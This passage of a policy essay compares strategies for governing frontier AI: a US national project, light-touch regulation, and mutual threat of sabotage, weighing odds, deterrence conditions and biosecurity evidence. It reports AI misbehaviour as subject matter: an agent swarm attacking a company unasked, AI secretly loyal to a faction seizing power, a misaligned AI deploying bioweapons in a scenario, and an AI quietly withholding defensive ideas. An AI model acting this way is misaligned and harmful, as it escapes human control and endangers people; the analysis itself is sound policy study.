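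Aschenbrenner admits that the temptation to crush opposition will be terrible, and hopes that the American constitutional tradition will contain it. His own argument about robotic soldiers weakens that hope, because a perfectly obedient army would free a president from the threat of mutiny just as it would a Chinese leader. Elections and courts might still restrain the president, but he would have less to fear from ignoring them.

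### What the list implies about the odds

The project has to avoid all seven failures. Suppose, as an illustration with invented numbers, that it has an 80 percent chance of avoiding each one and that the seven are independent, so that the outcome of one says nothing about the others. The chance of avoiding them all is then

0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21,

or about 21 percent. For an 80 percent chance overall, the project would need to avoid each failure with a probability of about 97 percent.

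Independence is doubtful, though. A competent project would probably do better at nearly everything. Suppose half of all possible projects are well run and have a 95 percent chance at each step, while the other half are badly run and have 65 percent. The average at each step is still 80 percent, but the chance of complete success rises to about 37 percent:

½ × 0.95⁷ + ½ × 0.65⁷ ≈ 0.37.

Other connections make matters worse. Moving fast protects the lead but leaves less time for alignment. Secrecy prevents theft, but a rival who can't see into a project may assume the worst about it. A greater military advantage makes the sixth failure less likely, but it gives rivals more reason to attack beforehand and leaders more power to abuse afterwards. If we know only that each step has an 80 percent chance of success, the overall chance could be anything from zero to 80 percent. It is zero if the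 failures rarely overlap and at least one always happens, and 80 percent if they only ever happen together.

Some items on the list also overlap. Sabotage by a rival appears both under war and among the reasons the project might gain no decisive advantage, so multiplying seven separate probabilities counts some of that danger twice.

So the 21 percent figure isn't an estimate of anything. A defender of the national project needs confidence in each step, given that the earlier ones have gone to plan. For example, they need to believe that this project would be careful about alignment after racing hard enough to stay ahead of China, not just that an AI project in general could be.

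Not every failure would be a catastrophe. If the project stalled for lack of chips, the United States could try something else. Advocates can also answer that even poor odds might beat the alternatives, since Aschenbrenner sees little chance of an adequate treaty. The seven failures show that the project is dangerous, but showing that it is worse than a Halt would require examining how the Halt could fail too.

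### Amodei's position in 2026

Amodei, one of the advocates whom Barnett and Scher cite, has since come to want a slower race. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* are that AI is speeding up AI research and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

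He proposes that outside evaluators work inside the AI companies. Companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spend it on alignment.

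Amodei still wants to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down, and he has called a global agreement on pace unlikely, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* (2026). In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He argued that authoritarian states must not build it first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that safe development is possible. But he also asked for legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI. Those limits would restrict the process by which Aschenbrenner's project was to reach superintelligence.

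The lead may not be large enough for this. If it is six months, and American companies drop to half speed while Chinese ones continue at full speed, the gap would close in a year, the low end of what Amodei hopes to gain. Chinese companies might slow down too if they depend on copying American models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and better protection against the theft and copying of models.

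People who want to race and people who want to stop both criticized his proposal. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump, who rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic, in trying to lead the industry by example, is racing to superintelligence and inducing others to race too. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, which Romero quotes, called the plan an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". If Beijing sees a plan to slow down that way, it seems unlikely to trust terms offered by a country that had just won the race.

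### A safer project, and a way out of it

Barnett and Scher think the government may well pursue the project despite the dangers, so they look for ways to make it marginally safer. One is to prepare alignment research in advance. If AI systems become able to do such research, a hurried project will have few experts to spare, so it would help to have detailed lists of problems and experiments ready to hand over.

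A project might instead seek one specific strategic capability, rather than build superintelligence and then ask it for weapons. This would keep the AI less intelligent and so less dangerous. Barnett and Scher suggest that AI workers no more capable than human ones might give the United States a large economic advantage, which it could perhaps convert into stable control. They also ask whether the United States could win other countries over without force, for example by demonstrating what it can do and credibly promising to share the benefits.

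The project would need a plan for trusting its systems as they grew stronger. Early on, the developers could argue that a system was too weak to do serious harm. Later they would have to show that their safeguards would contain it even if it were hostile, then that it had acceptable goals, and eventually that they could defer to its judgement. Barnett and Scher suspect that nobody can yet write a safe enough plan.

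Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development, but describes how such a project might restrain itself. Technical staff would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability, and whenever training grew by a set factor. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse to let the project train a new model. Urgent warnings would go through a channel modelled on CRITIC, the system American agencies use to send critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one.

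Much of this work, like export controls, would also serve an Off Switch. Intelligence about foreign AI projects is useful both for winning a race and for policing a treaty. If the government had gathered American developers into one project, it would have fewer to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, might allow the government to monopolise the necessary compute, which would in effect ban frontier training elsewhere. Lawyers dispute how far the act reaches.

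To help the project's leaders recognise when to change course, Barnett and Scher suggest testing models for deception, creating small examples of misaligned systems to study, and treating easier problems as evidence about harder ones. For instance, if developers can't stop users from using prompts to bypass a model's safeguards, they will probably also fail to build in more complicated safety properties.

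The project could then use its staff and chips for what Barnett and Scher call a "verification megaproject", which would build the technology for checking that every country has stopped. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes starting that work on the project's first day, along with a division to prepare for negotiations with rivals, so that the leaders would have another option.

They would still need a reason to change course. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about half a percent of American GDP in their peak years, and an AI project on that scale would have hired a large staff and made many promises by the time the warnings came. Barnett and Scher note that the people in power might have to give up that power. People would probably dispute the evidence of danger, and some advisers would say that China was only a few months behind.

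## The case for light-touch governance and the report's objections

Light-Touch leaves companies in charge of AI development but still gives government a role. Barnett and Scher imagine a US government that regulates the companies to reduce racing and buys AI from them for military and cyber work, much as it deals with defence contractors that otherwise run themselves. The approach stops being Light-Touch only when officials direct the research or stop it.

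### Why leave companies in charge

Companies already work under light-touch governance, so nobody has to design an institution or negotiate a treaty first, and useful products reach people quickly. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, makes the general argument that technology and economic growth have on balance done people enormous good, so delay deprives people of benefits. Like Aschenbrenner, he expects cheating to undermine a slowdown, though he says restraint can work for a while and cites nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far.

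Light-Touch might also alarm China less. A company that sells coding tools looks less like a bid for world domination than a military project does, so Beijing has less reason to race or to sabotage it. MIRI concedes only that the risk of war is slightly lower, since rivals may react to an American lead no matter who holds it.

The argument about power is better supported. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that if Western governments merged their AI efforts, the merged project would have no Western competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would have little commercial reason to sell its best systems, so the public might get only much weaker ones. It would also be closer to the president than any one of several companies could be. A small group inside it could more easily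 seize permanent control, perhaps by training the AI to be secretly loyal to them.

A government could write checks and balances into a single project, for example by letting many companies sell access to its models. Davidson and Hadshar think such rules would be fragile, because a project with that much power could drop them, whereas competing companies have to sell access to their models to stay in business.

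They also doubt that a merger would ease the race. It would end the competition among Western companies, but China might speed up and try harder to steal the results. Their best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, though they call the question very unclear. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which they acknowledge is lower than many estimates.

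That last number affects the whole argument. Suppose, with invented figures, that five companies each have a 10 percent chance of building a system that escapes control, and that the chances are independent. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

If each of five companies has a 1 percent chance of failing at alignment, the chance that at least one fails is about 5 percent. Someone who thinks alignment is hard will therefore worry more about extra developers, while someone who thinks it is easy can worry more about dictators. The companies use similar methods and data, so their failures are probably not independent. If they all share a flaw, five developers may be only slightly riskier than one.

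Barnett and Scher aren't sure that Light-Touch would spread power. They expect AI to produce massive economic inequality even with several developers, and they note that someone could still grab power by means such as extortion. Davidson and Hadshar argue for keeping several companies, but with considerable government involvement. They expect the US government to provide or require strong security, and suggest that a central body might have to approve the training of much more capable systems.

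### How the path might end

In one of the three endings that Barnett and Scher find plausible, the United States uses a decisive strategic advantage to make other countries accept limits on AI, as in a US National Project but with private companies largely in charge. Davidson and Hadshar want to stop any company from getting that far ahead. They suggest requiring the leading company to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation. This would narrow the gap between the leading companies, but it would also spread powerful models more widely, which Barnett and Scher want to avoid.

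The next ending relies on defensive acceleration, which means developing defensive technology fast enough to contain offensive uses of AI. Buterin set it out in *My techno-optimism* (2023). If it works, powerful AI can spread widely without disaster, because the defences limit the damage that terrorists and rogue systems can do. Buterin also wants the defences to work without a strong central authority, which might itself become the danger.

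In *d/acc*, Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Scientists sequence the virus, and a day later people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Most buildings already filter their air. About 60 percent of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they are infected, which is enough to make the outbreak shrink. MIRI's 2026 summary describes defensive acceleration as developing advanced military weapons for defence. That is misleading about Buterin's version, which is mostly about clean air, vaccines, secure software and better public information.

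The last ending is an international agreement with ways to check compliance. Barnett and Scher's example is *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), which proposes that member states commit to regulating frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, sharing the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keeping dangerous AI away from non-members. An international organisation would set standards, and each government would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts would inspect members, members would assess each other, and the most influential states would use their intelligence services. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models.

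Barnett and Scher describe this ending as the United States and China watching each other while both slowly build better AI. O'Keefe instead starts with the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe, which together contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. He leaves open whether other kinds of government could join.

An Off Switch would need much of the same monitoring as Chips for Peace, but it would let governments stop everyone, including companies that follow the rules. Under Chips for Peace, a company whose model has dangerous capabilities could often release it with safeguards, and a company that kept meeting the standards could continue towards superintelligence. Barnett and Scher think the power to stop everyone is essential because nobody can yet write an adequate standard. Scientists can't reliably tell aligned systems from misaligned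 ones, so a treaty can't ban only the misaligned ones. O'Keefe partly agrees, saying that today's methods of controlling AI may work less well once people can no longer judge the system's behaviour.

He has other doubts about his plan. Nobody knows whether inspectors could verify compliance at an acceptable cost. Members have to share enough to attract poorer countries, but a country might take the chips and leave. The plan also works best if private companies do most AI development, because governments may be reluctant to regulate their own projects. If Barnett and Scher are right that governments will get more involved, Chips for Peace becomes harder to run.

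The main penalty under Chips for Peace, expulsion, also depends on effective export controls, because a state that can buy smuggled chips has little to fear from it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysed the Trump administration's options for replacing President Biden's rule on chip exports. It argued that overly tight controls would shut American companies out of large markets and could lose the country its AI lead, while removing most controls on countries other than China would let large-scale smuggling continue. It recommended sorting countries into tiers and doing more against smuggling.

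### Racing, theft and open release

Barnett and Scher say all three endings fail if alignment is hard. Racing adds to the danger, so they look for ways to reduce it while leaving the companies in charge, such as independent compliance monitors, central allocation of compute, or sharing windfall profits so that companies lose less by coming second. Companies could also agree to slow down, but antitrust law might make this difficult.

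MIRI considers the theft of advanced AI systems close to certain on the current course. It expects companies to build these systems before they can protect them against a foreign intelligence service, and America's adversaries to steal them. Government help with security could change this, but it wouldn't solve the problem of open release. Once a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it can no longer watch how people use the model, cut off a dangerous user or take the model back.

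Biological weapons are the report's main example of a technology that is much easier to use for attack than to defend against, because an attacker needs only one pathogen that works and defenders have to protect whole populations. Nuclear deterrence offers little help, because a suicidal terrorist doesn't fear retaliation. Defensive acceleration would therefore have to block every weapon of mass destruction that AI makes available, which Barnett and Scher call a very strong requirement.

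The report does suggest ways to improve Light-Touch's chances. Governments could control the supply chains for dangerous technologies and monitor DNA synthesis, which might reduce some biological risks at low cost. AI systems could also watch for threats and then have their memories wiped to protect privacy. But these measures need more government involvement than Light-Touch implies.

### The defenders' reply

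Buterin wrote his most detailed defence in answer to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the scenario's worse ending, a misaligned AI quietly infects most of humanity with a dozen biological weapons and then triggers them. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put filters and sensors in our buildings.

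He gives rough numbers for airborne disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission fourfold. It might fall another threefold if people learned they were infected at once and stayed home, and by a further factor of 1.5 with a stronger immune response in the airways. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold. A carrier of a virus that normally spreads to 15 people would then infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out. But at the low end of his range, a tenfold reduction, each carrier would infect 1.5 people on average and the outbreak would grow.

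Buterin expects defenders to win in the end on software, because developers can use AI to find the bugs before release. He wants people to have an AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and protects them from manipulation. He admits that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous, and that his medical defences don't cover mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) or tiny killer drones. He thinks partial protection is still worth having, because an AI in a powerful position may not attack if the attack could fail.

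This last point applies more to rogue AI than to terrorists, because an AI that already runs much of the economy has a lot to lose from a failed attack. Stopping a suicidal group, which has little to lose, depends on the filters and vaccines working.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answers that nobody in his scenario knows how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He adds that by the time someone could build the protective systems, the misaligned AI might already be undermining the builders. In the same discussion, Abram Demski points out that AI would build the defences, and that the best systems could produce bad defences if they were allied. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, doubts that defences usually arrive before the problems they address. He asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of psychosis caused by AI before the problem appeared.

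Davidson, who is more hopeful, suggests that employees ask an AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and compare its answer with a list from human experts. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be some evidence that it was holding back. Kokotajlo thinks the AI could fund impressive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop it, and that the staff would never agree that this proved anything. He also fears that a well-behaved AI six months behind a hostile one would lose. Davidson thinks a six-month delay would matter much less, since both a takeover and the defences against it require years of physical construction.

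Kokotajlo and Buterin agree on more than this suggests. Kokotajlo accepts that longer timelines leave more room for defence, and Buterin supports slowing superintelligence down. In *d/acc*, Buterin considers what he would want if AI were very risky and might be only five years away. He would begin with legal liability. This would extend to the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that weren't enough, he would want the capacity to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips might need weekly approval from each of three international bodies to keep running.

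Buterin's proposal is very nearly an Off Switch, although he wants it for a short emergency rather than a moratorium of decades, and he would exempt consumer devices. Even he, the best-known advocate of the defensive strategy, would prepare a shutdown in case the defences were not ready in time.

### Evidence on misuse and spread

Much of the argument about open release depends on how much AI would help an amateur make a weapon. Early tests were reassuring. In one that O'Keefe cites, RAND researchers planned simulated biological attacks with AI assistants and got answers that were inconsistent, inaccurate or easy to find online. But he worried that later models might supply the know-how that attackers lack.

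*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test of this, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI chatbots. The other 77 people could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone, without protocols, and had to find the right materials in an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

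The main test was whether participants completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. More AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent, compared with 55.3 percent), but this difference also fell just short of statistical significance. In DNA assembly, the models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource.

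Only nine people finished, so the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so it might have hurt a little or helped a lot. AI users also got further through the work, doing better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

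So AI had not turned novices into virologists by mid-2025. Barnett and Scher's fear would have been premature for the models of that summer, but they were writing about more capable future systems. The trial provides little evidence about those systems or about trained biologists, who would already have the skills that most of these students could not master.

A company that serves a model from its own computers can turn on such classifiers. Once a company releases the weights openly, users can remove the safeguards. Barnett and Scher list as an open question whether developers can train a model so that nobody can undo its refusals.

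Powerful models can also spread because they become cheaper to make. California's failed bill SB-1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin notes that DeepSeek-V3 soon reached state-of-the-art quality for about $6 million. If training keeps getting three times as efficient each year and chip prices stay constant, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost about $11 million in two years and less than $4 million in three.

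The time defenders have to prepare therefore depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. A few months might be enough to use the better model to find and fix software bugs, but not to put air filters in every school and office. Unlike most people who fear misuse, Buterin favours some openness. He thinks defence is hopeless mainly where one developer gets far ahead of everyone else, so some spread of technology keeps a balance of power. Kokotajlo agrees with him that simply opposing open source is becoming riskier.

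### Whether governments will stay out

Barnett and Scher predict that Light-Touch won't last. They find it hard to imagine governments staying out once AI affects national security, for example by helping to design new weapons of mass destruction. Davidson and Hadshar agree that governments will want to be heavily involved, but think this could happen through contracts and partnerships, without a single national project.

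The federal government has become more involved, so far mostly by asking companies to act voluntarily. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that no court can enforce. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). On October 4 Trump chose Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026), but the appointment by itself places no duty on any company.

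States can pass binding laws, partly because a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation failed in 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but frontier developers must register with the state from November 2026, according to WXXI News in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026).

These steps support the prediction only in part, since some regulation is compatible with Light-Touch. Barnett and Scher also gave no date for it. A stricter test is whether a government can stop a company from training or releasing a model, and the White House accord doesn't give the US government that power.

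The European Union has gone further. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, fine companies that break them, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. But the EU has also postponed the act's duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission's power to have a model withdrawn covers only the European market, so it can't stop an American company from training the model in the United States.

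## The case for restraint by threat of sabotage and its stability

On the Threat of Sabotage path, a government restrains foreign AI projects outside the reach of its laws by damaging them, or by making their owners expect that it will. The best-known case for this approach is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. Their name for it, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares attack because the other would destroy it in return.

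### Why a bid for dominance invites sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government would see a rival close to superintelligence as a threat to its survival, whether or not the rival could control the system. The rival might gain weapons that nobody can resist, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. They therefore expect the government to disable the project before it is finished.

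A promise to use the technology peacefully wouldn't help much. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that such a promise from Washington would not reassure Russia, for example. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research and development. A country that started one a few months before its rivals might soon be too far ahead for them to catch up.

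Hendrycks and Khoja also think sabotage is feasible now. Frontier developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres that are too large and hot to hide easily underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. Developers could fix these weaknesses, but that would take time and money they need for the race.

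If both governments understand this, neither may have to attack, because leaders who expect a rival to sabotage their bid for dominance have less reason to begin one. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, MAIM's proponents predict that it will become the default regime as countries recognize the possibility.

Hendrycks and Khoja also recommend restraint by threat of sabotage. They want governments to tell each other which projects alarm them, keep data centres exposed to attack, and build them away from cities so that an attack kills fewer people. States would follow an escalation ladder, starting with covert interference and attacking openly only if milder steps failed. Inspections could later replace some of the spying. They hope the standoff will hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

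### How Threat of Sabotage differs from MAIM

In Barnett and Scher's scenario, fear of interference stalls AI progress in general and keeps capabilities low. MAIM targets only projects that could upset the balance of power and leaves room for ordinary commercial AI to advance. The proposal also calls for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and keeping the United States competitive, which could let much of today's race continue.

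Barnett and Scher are also less confident that anything like it will happen. They say it may be a default, but they are quite uncertain about how likely it is, what it would look like and how stable it would be.

Some criticisms of MAIM therefore apply less to Threat of Sabotage. If governments forbid only the final step to fully automated research, they have very little time to react. If they keep AI much weaker than that, they have more time, but they give up more of its benefits and have to interfere with many more projects.

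### What deterrence requires

David Abecassis of MIRI published *Refining MAIM* in April 2025, a month before the report came out. The essay, which gives his own views, compares MAIM with the conditions that deterrence theorists consider necessary. It defines deterrence as penalizing an action to make it less attractive, and lists seven conditions for it to succeed.

The first three conditions concern the red line, the limit that triggers a response. A rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing it, the state making the threat must be able to monitor it, and both must know where it is. The state making the threat also needs the means and the will to carry it out. The harm from the response must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must weigh harms and benefits when it decides.

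Abecassis uses American policy on Taiwan as an example. The United States wants to deter a Chinese invasion, and the implicit red line is the start of a large attack. Washington is deliberately vague about how it would respond, but everyone would know that an invasion had begun.

AI development has no equally obvious event. Hendrycks has proposed treating a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research as a red line. Abecassis thinks this is about as late as a government could react. Developers might also approach the line through many small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. In September 2026 Amodei was already crediting AI systems with much of the recent acceleration in AI, and it would be hard to say exactly when that began.

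Setting the line at an earlier capability is also difficult. A model trained to be excellent at programming will probably be better at AI research too, whether or not its developers intended that. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it after its initial training. A foreign government has to judge the model's capabilities from a distance.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. If talks fail to make a limit clear, a state can use mild sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far.

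This reply works better for uncertainty about the response than for uncertainty about the violation. People notice when a power grid goes down, but a laboratory could hand its research over to AI systems without any visible sign outside.

Under MAIM, threats are meant to persuade rivals to accept inspections, which would make violations easier to see. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't see. The government could instead threaten targets with no clear link to dangerous AI until its rival let inspectors in, but that would be blackmail, which states have good reason to resist.

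### Detection, response and breakout

Barnett and Scher say that countries must be able to detect and respond to dangerous AI development faster than any one of them can break out. The condition is

detection time + response time < breakout time.

All three are measured in the same units, and the clock starts when a country begins secretly going beyond the permitted level.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a government needs 3 months to detect a forbidden project and 2 months to disable it. If the project needs 12 months to reach the dangerous capability, the government can stop it with 7 months to spare. If better methods cut those 12 months to 4, the project finishes a month before the government can disable it. Monitoring that cuts detection to 1 month makes the arrangement stable again, because the government can then stop the project within 3 months.

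Better monitoring can't compensate for every reduction in breakout time. If a project could finish in less than 2 months, even instant detection would be too late, because the response alone takes 2 months. The government would have to prepare its attack in advance or make breakout slower.

Whether breakout takes long enough depends partly on how developers improve their systems. Barnett and Scher think a large initial training run would be relatively easy to disrupt, but further training of an existing model might give little warning, and AI systems that can automate research could make breakout very short.

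Estimates of these times differ widely. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months to years for an intelligence recursion to produce superintelligence. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold considers the possibility of a breakthrough within days or even hours. A government could worry about the fastest scenario even if it thought that scenario unlikely, since it may get only one chance to react.

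Arnold also doubts that governments would watch the right things. They can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms or more efficient use of data may matter as much. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because its developers needed much less infrastructure than their American competitors.

Mistakes in either direction would be dangerous. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to attack, although China only wants to build a national cloud computing service. Waiting for better evidence reduces the risk of such an error but delays detection. Each government also knows that its rival faces the same choice, so a country that expects an attack may decide to strike first.

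### Keeping thieves out while letting rivals in

Threat of Sabotage requires security that keeps terrorists out but lets rival governments see in and do damage, which is awkward to design. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, which a security officer at an AI company would normally consider terrible advice.

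The two aims conflict even when the only intruder is a rival government. Arnold points out that spies who enter a laboratory to check its progress may also steal the secrets their own country needs to catch up. A defender of MAIM, commenting on an article by two of its critics, suggested that stealing a model's weights could count as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the countries. Such theft might reassure the country that had fallen behind, but it would also spread the dangerous technology.

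The two countries would also differ in how well they could monitor each other. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate than American ones, because the Chinese government faces fewer limits on domestic surveillance. The stability condition could therefore hold for China's monitoring of the United States but not for American monitoring of China.

Agreed inspections would help, since inspectors can examine a data centre without leaving it open to hackers, but inspections wouldn't give a rival a way to stop the work. Barnett and Scher ask how countries could jointly create one, and look for a "palatable and viable version" of putting bombs under each other's data centres.

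### Whether sabotage would stop a project

A threat to disable a project deters only if the attack is likely to succeed. Abecassis expects most sabotage to cause delay. Developers watch training closely and can return to a saved copy of the model if something goes wrong. Attacks on hardware are hard to extend to many kinds of equipment in many places. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached.

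He has also seen the two countries sabotage each other's AI projects in tabletop exercises, where participants play out a crisis. The attacks slowed development, but he hadn't encountered an exercise where they stopped it, even when they included military strikes. He acknowledges that the sample is small, and the results depend on what the exercise designers assumed.

RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised a similar objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr later summarised it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic because they are thinking of a few very large facilities that frontier training currently depends on. A government might be able to disable those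 without being able to shut down a whole national industry.

Sabotage may also become less effective with use. Each attack reveals a weakness that the victim can repair, and Barnett and Scher ask whether saboteurs might eventually run out of usable methods. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each attack destroys four months of work and the saboteur needs two months to prepare the next one, so the project makes no lasting progress. If better defences limit the damage to one month of work, the project gains two months of work and loses one every two months, so it advances at half speed.

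Abecassis doubts that delay alone would deter a government that expected to win lasting dominance or feared that its rival would. The saboteur might then threaten wider punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Theorists call this deterrence by punishment, as opposed to deterrence by denial, which makes the forbidden project likely to fail. Credible denial is usually considered more stable, so a government that switched to punishment because its sabotage was too weak would increase the danger of war.

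A threatened government might also have little reason to stop voluntarily. Hendrycks and Khoja report an argument by Rehman and colleagues that a government loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having a rival destroy it. If so, leaders may as well continue and hope to finish first. The comparison leaves out the risk of a wider conflict, though, and a government might accept limits on one project if it could keep the rest of its AI industry.

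Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a government determined to race. Protecting a project from attack would divert resources from research. Threats tied to especially risky methods might push developers towards safer ones. And if a country hardened its data centres while refusing to negotiate, others would learn something about its intentions. These benefits would still be much smaller than the stalled progress that defines Threat of Sabotage.

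### Whether states would risk it

Even a government with effective methods of sabotage might be afraid to use them. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could further deter sabotage by promising massive retaliation and moving its data centres underground.

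Today, governments treat training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. MAIM requires them to regard some training as an act of war too. Hendrycks and Khoja think this will change once officials understand the stakes. They argue that nuclear deterrence would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They describe sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total power, and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

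Iran is an imperfect comparison because it couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons. Barnett and Scher's other examples are Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear weapons programme and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. None of the targets had a nuclear arsenal comparable to China's or America's, and Barnett and Scher note that past sabotage has typically occurred during wartime.

Wildeford and Delaney also argue that AI lacks the certainty that made nuclear deterrence work. A country can see a nuclear attack coming, identify the attacker and be confident that enough of its weapons will survive to strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja object that this is the wrong standard for MAIM, because MAIM relies on attacking before a rival's project succeeds. Saboteurs don't need a retaliatory force that can survive a first strike, and their actions may discourage a developer even if nobody can identify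 them.

That answers part of the criticism but raises another difficulty. Mazarr says that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which kept the peace because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on striking first. Rehman and colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studied the other's projects with near paranoia and could easily misread them.

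Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would create these dangers anyway, because states would be tempted to attack even without a doctrine of sabotage. They add that clear communication and gradual responses should make accidents less likely. They are probably right that frightened governments would consider sabotage whether or not anyone had named the strategy. It's less clear that governments would follow an agreed escalation ladder if they thought they had only a few weeks to act.

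Barnett and Scher consider the risk of war high on this path and want to prevent sudden escalation. They suggest emergency communication channels and clear ways to back down. Governments might also demonstrate that any strike would hit data centres and spare cities. These measures could limit a conflict, although a leader who expected to lose a decisive struggle might not believe that cities would be spared.

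Delaney offers a rough estimate of whether China and the United States would behave as MAIM's authors expect. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI development by at least six months. If that also happened, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down to avoid a world war. The chance of all three is

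0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

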